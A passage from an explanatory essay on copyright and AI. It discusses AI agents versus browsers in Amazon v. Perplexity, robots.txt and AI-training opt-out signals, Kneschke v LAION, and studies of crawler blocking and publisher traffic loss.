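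A more informative ruling came in a case that fourteen publishers, including The Atlantic, Forbes and The Guardian, brought against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss their claim over what they called "substitutive summaries". Cohere had argued that its summaries took only facts, but she held that the publishers had plausibly alleged that the summaries also copied the articles' expression. At that stage a judge assumes that the complaint is true, so the publishers still had to prove their claim.

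American courts are thus separating facts from expression much as Szpunar did, but a company that has copied expression can still plead fair use. That defence looks weaker for retrieval than for training. The US Copyright Office wrote in its 2025 report that retrieval is less likely to be transformative where the system summarises the works it fetches, such as news articles, instead of linking to them. The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS, which had used Westlaw's headnotes to build a rival research tool, also helps publishers, since a service that fetches and reports the day's news has much the same purpose as a newspaper.

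### The user's browser, or a bot

An answer engine looks somewhat like a publisher, since it serves millions of people. A software agent is harder to classify because it acts for one user, for instance by opening pages, clicking buttons and filling in forms. When a person tells an agent to open an article and report its contents, the person might be reading through an advanced browser, or a company's bot might be reading the contents and passing them on.

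In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its bots to get into sites that had blocked them. Perplexity replied, among other things, that an assistant that fetches a page because a user has just asked about it is not a crawler, since it does not collect pages for later use or for training. Perplexity was in effect comparing its assistant to a browser. People already use software to read web pages, including ad blockers, translation tools and the screen readers that blind people use. Ordinary browsers copy every page they display, and the EU's Court of Justice held in the Meltwater litigation that viewers need no permission for those copies. It seems arbitrary to let a person read a page, or have a program read it aloud, but forbid a program that summarizes it.

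Website owners reply that an agent resembles a browser only superficially. A browser shows the page the user picked, along with its advertisements and invitation to subscribe. An agent asked to find the best washing machine may choose and open thirty reviews, none of which its user sees. Often the AI company's servers download the page and send the user only the answer, so the site cannot identify, persuade or charge its visitor.

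A chatbot or agent that fetches a page can resemble a browser or a search engine, depending on the product. A user who pastes in a link has chosen the page, so the agent is acting much like a browser. The more the program selects sources for itself, the more it resembles the search engines that publishers are suing. Comparing it to one reader's browser is also implausible if the company keeps the page and uses it to answer other people's questions.

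AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt should apply when a user asks for a page. In guidance to website owners in late 2025, Perplexity and Google said their programs for such fetches generally ignore robots.txt, and OpenAI warned that robots.txt rules might not apply to fetches by ChatGPT. Anthropic committed to obeying robots.txt even when a Claude user had asked for the page. A site that disallowed all four companies' fetchers could therefore expect to keep out Claude, but the others might still get in, even if a person wanted the same thing from each.

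### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first important American ruling on agents concerns shopping. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and look for or buy products on request. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give the assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the line of text by which a browser or bot identifies itself to a website. With one, Amazon could have recognised and blocked the assistant.

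Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and California's equivalent. It argued that a company acting for customers should identify itself and accept a shop's decision to turn it away. Perplexity answered that its assistant was the customer's agent and had whatever permission the customer had.

On 9 March 2026 a federal district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered Amazon's own permission decisive, even if customers had let the assistant into their accounts. An earlier case supported that view. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power Ventures had broken the same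 law by continuing to collect data from Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account owners had consented.

The Ninth Circuit paused the order against Comet after eight days, before it could have much effect. Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) reports that during argument in June, one of the judges worried that upholding the order could have "unintended consequences" because Amazon was relying on a law much older than AI agents.

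On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an AI agent, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, is probably the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers.

The judges reached this result by examining how the software works, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes their description. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The assistant therefore depends on both the user and Perplexity, but the browser that visits Amazon runs on the user's machine, whereas Power Ventures had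 connected to Facebook from computers it controlled.

The ruling is a narrow victory for the idea that an agent is the user's browser. The judges limited it to the facts of the case and did not decide whether agents might be liable under other laws, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. The court's emphasis on the user's machine also offers little help to chatbots that fetch pages from their companies' own data centres. Two assistants could give a shopper the same advice about the same washing machine, but only the one running in the shopper's browser could rely on the court's reasoning, and a company can change where its assistant runs much more easily than a newspaper can change its business.

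### Who makes the copy?

Amazon complained about access, so the judges did not have to consider copyright. If the page were a newspaper article, each screenshot sent to Perplexity's servers would copy part of it, and someone would be responsible for that copy.

Courts have given inconsistent answers about similar machines. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that when a cable company stored subscribers' video recordings on its own equipment, the subscriber who pressed the record button made the copy. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled the other way on a related question, in a case against Aereo. The company assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna and a personal copy of the television programme they had chosen, but the Court held that Aereo itself was performing the programmes to the public because its service was so much like cable television.

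The EU's Court of Justice took the stricter view in *VCAST* (2017). Customers chose Italian television programmes, and VCAST recorded them to online storage that the customers had bought from another company. Italian law lets people record television for private use, but the Court held that VCAST could not rely on that exception because it gave customers access to the programmes as well as recording them.

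An agent working inside a newspaper subscriber's browser has a better case than VCAST. The subscriber has already paid for the article and opened it, so the agent gives her no new access. If she asks for a summary, even a very close one, the newspaper loses little. Article 15's exemption for private uses by individual users fits her situation well. However, Szpunar's approach to chatbots would treat the provider as the one using the article if such summaries were part of its business model.

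That argument is much weaker if the agent gets past a paywall for someone who has not subscribed, since she could not have read the article in an ordinary browser. It fails if Perplexity keeps the screenshot and uses it to answer the next person who asks, because that person has paid nothing, chosen no page, and receives the article from Perplexity's server.

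## Can website signals keep machine uses apart?

The local newspaper with the lido story wants people to read the story and search engines to list it, but does not want an AI company to train on it or a chatbot to retell it. In the EU, Article 4 gives the newspaper's objection to training legal force against companies if the objection is machine-readable. The newspaper therefore has to tell programs what they may do with a page they can already open.

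### What a robots.txt file asks for

The usual tool is a robots.txt file. Website owners had used such files for decades before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published the format as a standard in September 2022. The newspaper's file might read:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
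Disallow: /
```

Each group names a robot and lists the paths it should avoid. The asterisk stands for every robot without a group of its own, so the site owner is asking robots in general to stay out of the drafts folder and GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to stay out of the whole site.

Google's ordinary crawler fetches the page for search, and no separate robot called Google-Extended visits the site. Google treats the third group as an instruction about how it may use the copy. According to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*, the setting covers training future Gemini models and grounding answers in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers. It does not affect whether or where the site appears in search results. So robots.txt can distinguish between purposes as well as between robots, but only where a company has provided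 a setting for that purpose.

Robots.txt does not block crawlers. *AIPREF update*, a blog post on the IETF's work, calls it "little more than a polite request". To block crawlers, a site has to recognise them by their names or network addresses and refuse to send them the page.

The file also misses a good deal even when every robot obeys it:

- A new AI company's crawler falls under the asterisk, so it may take everything except the drafts. If the newspaper tightens that group, it also shuts out new search engines and archives that it might have welcomed.
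- The file covers one website. It has no effect on a copy of the story on a partner's site, or on a copy that somebody collected last year.
- Google-Extended does not reach AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, because Google treats them as part of search.

Google began to offer a control for its AI search summaries only under pressure from the UK's competition regulator, which had imposed a binding requirement by June 2026. The new switch is in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. According to Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results*, Google planned to test it with a few British sites before offering it worldwide. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that the switch does not affect training, so a newspaper that wants to appear only in Google's list of links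 needs both the switch and Google-Extended. The European Commission has also sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's search opt-out, with answers due on 28 August, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*.

### Kneschke v LAION

Many site owners have never edited a robots.txt file and instead state their objection to machine use in their terms and conditions. The leading European case on whether that works concerns a single photograph.

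Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, offered his pictures through a stock photo agency whose website prohibited automated downloading. In 2021 LAION, a German non-profit that does AI research, downloaded one of his pictures from that site while building a public dataset called LAION-5B. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* gives the dataset's size as more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and texts. The dataset contains links to the images, not the images themselves. LAION used its copy of the photograph to check, with an already trained model, whether the picture matched its description, and did not use the copy to train a model.

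The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It held that LAION was carrying out scientific research and could rely on the German version of Article 3, under which an opt-out has no effect. That was enough to decide the case, but the judges added that Article 4 would probably not have helped LAION, because the agency had reserved its rights in its terms. They suggested that ordinary prose could count as machine-readable now that language models can process it.

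The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025 and held that both exceptions covered LAION, but it disagreed with the lower court about the prose terms. According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the court required that a program be able to interpret the text, not just capture it, so that an automated process leaves the reserved content alone. The agency's terms failed this test partly because the court judged them by the technology of the second half of 2021, before language models that could do this were widely available. They also failed because they didn't mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether a ban on automated downloading included it.

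The appeal ruling is narrower than it looks. Paul Keller, who wrote Open Future's analysis and is an editor of the IETF's draft vocabulary for AI preferences, doubts that a court would rule the same way on identical facts from 2025. LAION would also have won under the research exception, without any finding about machine-readability.

Kneschke appealed again, to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported on 9 September that the court was poised to send the case to the EU's Court of Justice, with questions about mining, research and machine-readable opt-outs. The case would be a better test than *Like Company v Google* in one respect, since LAION undoubtedly copied the photograph. But the EU judges could still avoid the subject of training, because the dispute concerns a dataset.

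Under this result, a research body may ignore photographers' opt-outs and publish a list of their pictures for anyone to use. A company that trains on the list has to download the pictures itself, and the opt-outs apply to those downloads. The photographers' protection therefore depends on whether the company checks each website's reservation instead of assuming that the researchers have cleared the list.

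### What counts as machine-readable?

Judges elsewhere have also disagreed about whether a reservation written in prose is valid, according to Open Future. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that Article 4 prescribes no technical standard, but that automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. In October 2025 a Danish commercial court was much more lenient, accepting that a scraping ban written on a public web page could qualify. Neither case was about AI training.

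Advocate General Szpunar's position is closer to the Dutch one. According to KIberblick, he described robots.txt as a common way to opt out and mentioned Google-Extended. He thought terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them, and that common standards would be ideal.

Any current chatbot can explain what "no automated downloading" means, but a crawler that visits millions of sites also has to find the page with the terms, work out which content they cover, and decide whether a phrase such as "personal use only" rules out mining, in every language on the web. LAION argued on appeal that a reservation is machine-readable only if software can locate, understand and classify it without the risk of mistakes. If software judged 99% of ten million sites correctly, it would get 100,000 wrong. Some owners would lose protection they had asked for, and others would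 have their content left out of datasets they were happy to have it in.

That is a good argument for a standard format, but LAION's version sets too high a standard, since even lawyers make mistakes when they read. A company that sells a model to review contracts is in a weak position to complain that it can't read a website's terms. The cost of reading them falls every year, and Szpunar's test accounts for this because it depends on what crawlers can do now.

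In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits AI training data, examined the websites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. Robots.txt rules fully restricted about 5% of the text, while terms of service restricted crawling for 45%. Not all of those terms would be valid reservations in the EU, but if reservations written in prose count, the amount of material that is off limits could be several times larger than robots.txt alone would suggest.

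The weakness of Szpunar's approach is that the same sentence may have no effect in one year and full effect in another. A site owner can't know whether the sentence has effect, because that depends on software somebody else runs. It is safest for the newspaper to state its objection in both forms.

Better reading software won't help when the reservation is somewhere the crawler never visits. According to the Suno judgment, published by Gesetze Bayern (2026), GEMA had reserved the rights to its whole repertoire in the legal notice on its own website. A program that collects a song from a video platform need not visit GEMA's site. Robots.txt has the same limitation because it applies to a website, not to a work. Reservations in a file's metadata stay with the picture or recording, but anyone who reposts it can remove them.

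### One signal for four companies

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared signal against training. On the same day Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted the specification to the IETF and told its mailing list that Anthropic had started building support. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, explains how it works. The site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group, but puts a use where the robot's name would normally go. The newspaper could add:

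```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-releases/
```

With this group, the newspaper asks every participating company not to train generative AI on its site, apart from the press releases. The longest matching path takes precedence, so the "Allow" line applies to pages in the press release folder. Kelley's draft adds no new grammar to robots.txt, so many existing crawlers can process the group with little change. The newspaper no longer has to learn the names of participating companies' training crawlers.

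The four companies have not promised quite the same thing:

| Company | When | What the signal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Training, with a separate preference for grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training and grounding in Gemini |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training |
| Anthropic | Work under way, no date given | Training |

The same line will therefore have different effects at different companies. At Google it will keep the newspaper out of both training and Gemini answers that cite web pages, so the newspaper can't use it to refuse training and still be cited. Microsoft will let a publisher decide about grounding separately, but warns that refusing may make the publisher less visible in its AI products. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says that the company's existing crawler controls will stay in force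 alongside the signal. Meta has not committed to the signal, according to Abu-Fadel's *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (2026).

The specification is an individual draft, so it has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit one, and people submit more than a thousand a year. This one expires on 3 May 2027. The IETF's AI Preferences working group has two drafts that are further along, and it has not yet considered adopting Kelley's. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, called the companies' joint endorsement of an unreviewed draft "the antithesis" of the process.

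Alissa Cooper, who runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, thinks that formal status may not matter much. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), she observes that support from the four largest search and AI providers could make the signal a standard in practice whatever the IETF decides. She objects to what the signal leaves out. Google and Microsoft control almost the entire web search market, and the working group had a definition of search that the draft could have used. The two companies could have let a site allow search and refuse AI training in a few lines, but they did not. The draft also gives sites no general way to refuse use at answer time, where the industry's attention has moved.

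Cooper's criticism is about what publishers are losing, because opting out of training does not stop a chatbot from fetching the lido story and depriving the newspaper of a visit.

Other critics doubt the promise itself. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that handles advertising for independent websites, called the signal "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. He still thought it worth having. Springer also complained that the draft treats training as permitted until a publisher objects. In the EU, that is really a complaint about Article 4, which works the same way. The complaint has more force in the UK, where a commercial developer does not gain permission just because a publisher hasn't objected.

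### Why search is hard to define

The working group has spent about two years trying to write definitions for the choices that publishers want. The September 2026 version by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has three categories:

- **AI Training** is using material to modify the learned parameters of a generative model.
- **AI Use** is giving material to a generative model as input, unless the user provided it directly.
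- **Search** is using material in an application whose main purpose is to select material and send users to it. The result must link to the original, and any excerpt must help users judge whether the result is relevant. Summaries don't count.

Under the draft's sample notation, the newspaper could write `train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y`. The draft carries a warning that none of this has consensus. Cooper reports that the group has nearly settled the definition of training and, after more heated discussion, has mostly agreed on search for now. It is still arguing about the use of content at answer time.

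One reason is that search engines are AI systems that train models to rank pages and run them on every query. If a ban on AI training applied to those models, a search engine could not rank the newspaper's story properly, and the newspaper would lose the readers it was trying to keep. The draft avoids this by letting permission for search override the other two categories. A search engine may train models on the story as long as it uses them only to produce links and excerpts.

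This approach distinguishes uses by their output, much as American judges did in the HathiTrust and Google Books cases. It doesn't matter what the ranking model learns from the story if the user receives a link and a few lines. The approach is probably the only workable one, since publishers can see the output but nobody outside the company can see how it was produced.

The distinction between search and AI answers is harder to apply when one product does both. The *AIPREF update* post describes search engines and chatbots as points on a continuum. A results page may show links above or below a summary written from the same pages. A company can separate the ranking of links from their display. In a chatbot, however, the step that reads the sources has to pass its conclusions to the step that writes the answer, and those conclusions may include a newspaper's story.

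The definition of AI Use excludes material that the user provides directly, and the group has an open issue about whether pasting a link counts as providing the material. This is a version of the argument over whether an agent is the reader's browser. Some definitions would take effect only when a person sees the output. The blog post calls this idea appealing but questions whether it can work, because sites increasingly struggle to tell whether a visitor is human and an agent may produce output that no person ever sees.

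Publishers have also asked for a signal that refuses every automated use. Such a signal would be trivial to define and would cover uses that nobody has invented yet. Opponents call it too broad. If it had been common ten years ago, it would have covered generative AI before anyone knew to object to it. Whether that counts for or against the signal depends on one's view of generative AI.

While the group debated, others published their own vocabularies. Cloudflare launched one in September 2025 with separate labels for training, AI input and search. A group of mainly American publishers followed in December with Really Simple Licensing, which adds licence terms. Two other protocols deal specifically with the European opt-out. The European Commission has consulted on a list of protocols that model providers would have to recognise under the AI Act. With such a list, a small publisher would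 at least know which ones are worth using.

### Do crawlers obey?

The *AIPREF update* post says that most crawlers respect robots.txt, and plausibly attributes this to pressure from competitors. An AI company that ignored the file would push sites to block crawlers outright, which would hurt other AI companies too. This pressure works best on large companies with a reputation to protect.

Data on how often bots ignore robots.txt are patchy. TollBit, a company that charges bots for access to publishers' sites, found that fetches made despite a robots.txt rule against them rose from about 3% of AI bots' requests in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits when publishers worry about bots, and some of those fetches probably came from assistants acting on a user's request, which several companies openly exempt from robots.txt. Even so, these caveats don't easily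 explain a fourfold rise in half a year.

More recently, the firm ScalePost tracked about one billion requests that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made to more than 50 publisher sites over 30 days in autumn 2026. Abu-Fadel reports that only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. But a crawler does not need to fetch the file again for every page, and 0.15% still comes to about 1.5 million requests, or as many as 1,000 a day for the average site. The crawlers evidently check the file often, though the figure does not show whether they follow it.

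Signals based on purpose will be harder to check than the old ones. If GPTBot fetches a page that the newspaper has closed to it, the visit appears in the newspaper's server logs. But if Google's ordinary crawler fetches a story for search, the logs look the same whether or not the story ends up in a training set. According to the blog post, sites have no obvious way to verify that companies respect their preferences. Keller and Thomson's draft describes following a preference as the recipient's choice.

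### Is robots.txt binding?

A US court has held that robots.txt files do not control access to a work under the law against breaking digital locks. Ziff Davis, which publishes technology and gaming sites, claimed that OpenAI broke this law by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting round a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025. According to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI* (2025), he compared the files to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. Eric Goldman's blog's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* quotes his explanation that a crawler needs no key and can disregard the request. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, also refused to let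 Ziff Davis add allegations about industry practice and about changes that OpenAI had made to GPTBot. Other claims in the case survived, so the ruling does not mean that OpenAI was free to copy the articles.

In the EU, the file may count as an opt-out under Article 4. If the Court of Justice agrees with Szpunar that robots.txt is a valid way to opt out, following the same two lines of text that are only a request in New York will be a condition of lawful training there. Most of the largest model companies have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow machine-readable preferences.

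American publishers who want something stronger than a signal have to put up a barrier, and judges disagree about those too. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to keep bots off its results pages while letting people through. SerpApi sells data it collects from those pages, and Reddit sued because the data included excerpts from its users' posts. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court let the claim proceed, rejecting the argument that a barrier cannot control access if people can still see the same content. But Manic's *Google Lost Its Scraping Case* (2026) explains that a judge dismissed Google's own claims against SerpApi in July 2026, on the ground that a barrier guarding advertising revenue does not protect copyright.

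If the reasoning in Reddit's case prevails, American law will recognise access controls that admit people but block machines, and website owners will be able to make a legal distinction that Congress never made. But these controls have to tell people and machines apart, which is difficult when a machine operates through the reader's own browser.

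## Do people share less when machines can use their work?

Site owners who cannot block machines without also blocking readers can block both, by putting pages behind a login or publishing nothing. Lawmakers grant copyright partly to encourage people to publish. If an exception for machine analysis led many people to stop publishing, it would undermine that aim even if no single act of training harmed an author.

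People often cite three developments as signs that this is happening, but they have different causes:

- People withhold work because they object to machines training on it.
- Publishers lose visits because a chatbot or a search summary answers the reader's question.
- People stop posting in public because they now ask a chatbot instead.

A law about training would directly affect only people's decisions to withhold their work. If a country required a licence for every training copy, an illustrator who had taken down her portfolio in protest might put it back. But a search engine could still summarise the facts in a news story, and a programmer who got a working answer from a chatbot would still have no reason to post the question on a forum. A strict law might send some people back to websites by making chatbots worse or more expensive, but that effect would be indirect.

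### Photographers whose pictures trained machines

The best evidence on withholding comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. In summer 2020 Unsplash released 25,000 images as a dataset for training commercial AI systems. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared 8,298 photographers whose work was in the dataset with 3,754 whose work was not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards the photographers in the dataset uploaded about 37% to 40% fewer new pictures and were more likely to stop contributing than the others.

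According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, the gap widened after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors. Photographers in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training on its images. These results are consistent with an objection to training, although nobody asked the photographers for their reasons. Many of them also post on Instagram, and their activity there did not change significantly, so they had apparently not given up photography or moved their pictures to another site.

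Unusually, these photographers had already allowed free use of their pictures, so the release did not depend on a copyright exception. They could also find out that their work was in the dataset, which most people can't. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of the economic effects of changing copyright law, reports a survey of artists in which 22% knew their work had been used for AI training and 63% were unsure. People don't withhold work over training they don't know about, so silent scraping probably causes less withholding than Unsplash's release did. The EU's rule that developers must summarise their training data could lead more authors to withdraw, because more of them would find out that their work was used.

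The effect on the collection was much smaller than the effect on the photographers. Peukert and colleagues estimate that, over three years, the release made new uploads about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive. They also report that the whole library grew from 1.9 million to 5.0 million images. That growth is consistent with their result, since the library might have grown faster without the release, but it shows that a site can lose much of one group's work and still expand.

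### Websites that turn crawlers away

A website can refuse AI crawlers while still letting people read its pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked such refusals through monthly snapshots of 14,000 websites behind three large collections of training text. The share of text from sites that fully barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among the news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

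Later researchers counted websites instead of text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6% of the top one million sites fully blocked OpenAI's GPTBot in August and September 2025. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3,445,751 sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and found much lower rates of objection, with the share opting out of AI training ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

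The figures differ mainly because popular sites opt out much more often. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% opted out. Many of the sites that developers value most have opted out, though most of the web has not.

Even these counts are a poor measure of what site owners think, because many owners did not write the opt-out. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, preselects a setting that allows search and refuses AI training. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found the opt-out line appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. That template accounts for 78% of all Czech opt-outs and 70% of Slovak ones. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

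Where owners have to switch an opt-out on themselves, at most 2.1% do. The others may not mind training, may not know about the setting, or may worry about disappearing from AI search, and Lawenda's data don't show which. The study also misses blocks that companies such as Cloudflare apply inside their networks, because these don't appear in a site's files. The true rate of refusal is therefore higher than the measured rate, though the rate of deliberate refusal may well be lower.

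### Clicks that never reach the publisher

Search summaries can reduce visits to a publisher's site whether or not the publisher objects to training. The clearest evidence on individual searchers comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which uses browsing records of 68,879 searches by 900 adults in an American survey panel. About 18% of the searches produced one of Google's AI Overviews. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They very rarely clicked on the sources that the summary cited.

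The researchers caution that this does not prove that summaries caused the difference. Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others, and someone who wants a single fact may never have planned to click. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April 2025, after people had searched, so some people may not have seen the summary the study attributes to them.

Even if summaries caused the whole difference, they would have reduced the number of searches that led to a click by only about 8% at that time. Without summaries, 15 of every 100 searches would have led to a click. With summaries on 18 of the 100, the number would have been 82 × 0.15 + 18 × 0.08, or about 13.7. A larger loss would require wider use of summaries or some other cause.

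*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) has a stronger design. It compares traffic to English Wikipedia with traffic to the same articles in other languages when Google introduced its summaries, and estimates that the English version lost about 100 million visits from search each month. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) puts the loss at about 15%. Wikipedia's loss is a poor guide to the effect on other sites, though, because its readers often want the kind of short fact that a summary supplies.

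Publishers' own figures are more dramatic and harder to interpret. Chartbeat, a company that measures website audiences, found that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that this was twice as steep as the previous year's fall. In mid-2025 a trade body's survey of premium publishers had found a median drop of only 10%. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that DMG Media, owner of the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025. A publisher lobbying a regulator has an incentive to pick its worst figure, and the largest fall doesn't show the average.

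Total traffic to news sites has fallen too. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that American visits to top news sites fell 30%, from a peak of about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But there was a presidential election in November 2024, so almost any later month would look low by comparison.

None of these publisher figures comes with a comparison group, and the declines may have other causes. Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that direct visits were already falling and that AI is not the root cause. Chartbeat's data show the opposite for direct visits, which grew while Google traffic shrank (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*). If readers are reaching publishers by other routes, the 40% fall in Google traffic overstates the damage.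 Search engines supplied only 12% of North American publishers' page views by the third quarter of 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*), but Southern notes that a smaller share does not by itself prove that search sent fewer readers.

Chatbots are unlikely to send publishers enough readers to make up for the visitors lost from Google. Jarboe (2026), in *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*, reports that 95% of the clicks leaving ChatGPT go to a handful of sites. Many publishers have had large losses of visitors from Google, but outside Wikipedia it remains unsettled how much of the loss comes from AI summaries.

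### News sites that blocked AI crawlers

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tested whether publishers that are losing readers can protect their traffic by blocking AI crawlers. They followed 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which added rules against AI crawlers to their robots.txt files, most of them in the second half of 2023. Because the sites added these rules at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare weekly visits to each site that blocked with visits to sites that had not yet blocked or never did.

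Newspapers that blocked crawlers lost about 7% of their visits within six weeks. Two commercial traffic services and a panel of households gave similar estimates. The panel records only human visits, so its estimate can't reflect a drop in bot traffic, but it is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Only one of the two traffic services gave a statistically significant result. Beyond about 20 weeks, the estimates stay negative but are no longer significant. Sites ranked 101 to 500 by traffic showed no loss.

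It is hard to see how blocking could reduce readership so quickly, since a robots.txt rule does not change a model that a company has already trained, and chatbots were sending newspapers few visitors at the time. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocking newspapers less, so fewer people thought of visiting them. They found no sign that newspapers blocked because traffic was already falling, and 19 of the 24 changed nothing else in the file. Because the sample is only 30 sites and the main analysis stops in May 2024, before Google's summaries arrived, the safest conclusion is that blocking did not win readers back.

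The same study offers some evidence that newspapers kept producing content. Between November 2022 and May 2024 they did not cut editorial hiring relative to other jobs, and the editorial share of job advertisements rose. They did not publish text faster, but their pages gained 68.1% more interactive elements and 50.1% more advertising technology relative to retail sites, a shift towards material that a chatbot cannot easily reproduce.

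### What a machine visit would have to pay

Lost visits can be used to set a price per page fetched. Suppose a local newspaper's site gets 100,000 visits a month and earns 1 cent from each, or $1,000 in all. If chatbot answers take away 30% of the visits, the newspaper loses $300 a month. If AI companies' programs fetch its pages 50,000 times a month, a charge of 0.6 cents per fetch would make up the loss.

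price per fetch = (visits lost × income per visit) ÷ paid fetches

The newspaper has lost 30,000 visits worth 1 cent each, so it needs to charge 0.6 cents for each of the 50,000 fetches to recover the 30,000 cents. The charge per fetch is lower than the value of a human visit here only because there are more fetches than lost visits.

The price the newspaper needs depends heavily on how many fetches companies pay for. If only 10,000 come from companies willing to pay, the price rises to 3 cents, three times what a reader brings in. If charging 0.6 cents makes the companies halve their fetching, the newspaper needs to charge 1.2 cents. At 0.6 cents a fetch, the operator of an agent that opens thirty reviews to choose a washing machine would owe 18 cents, which could be more than it earns from the question.

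The newspaper usually has no legal claim to this money when the answers relay only facts, so it would have to charge for access instead. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but write that licensing is "unlikely to fully replace lost referral, advertising, and affiliate revenue". Their doubt deserves some weight because they work for Cloudflare, which sells tools for charging crawlers.

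### Questions that nobody posts

Programmers used to post questions publicly on Stack Overflow, where volunteers answered them and later visitors found the answers by searching. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could answer many of the same questions privately.

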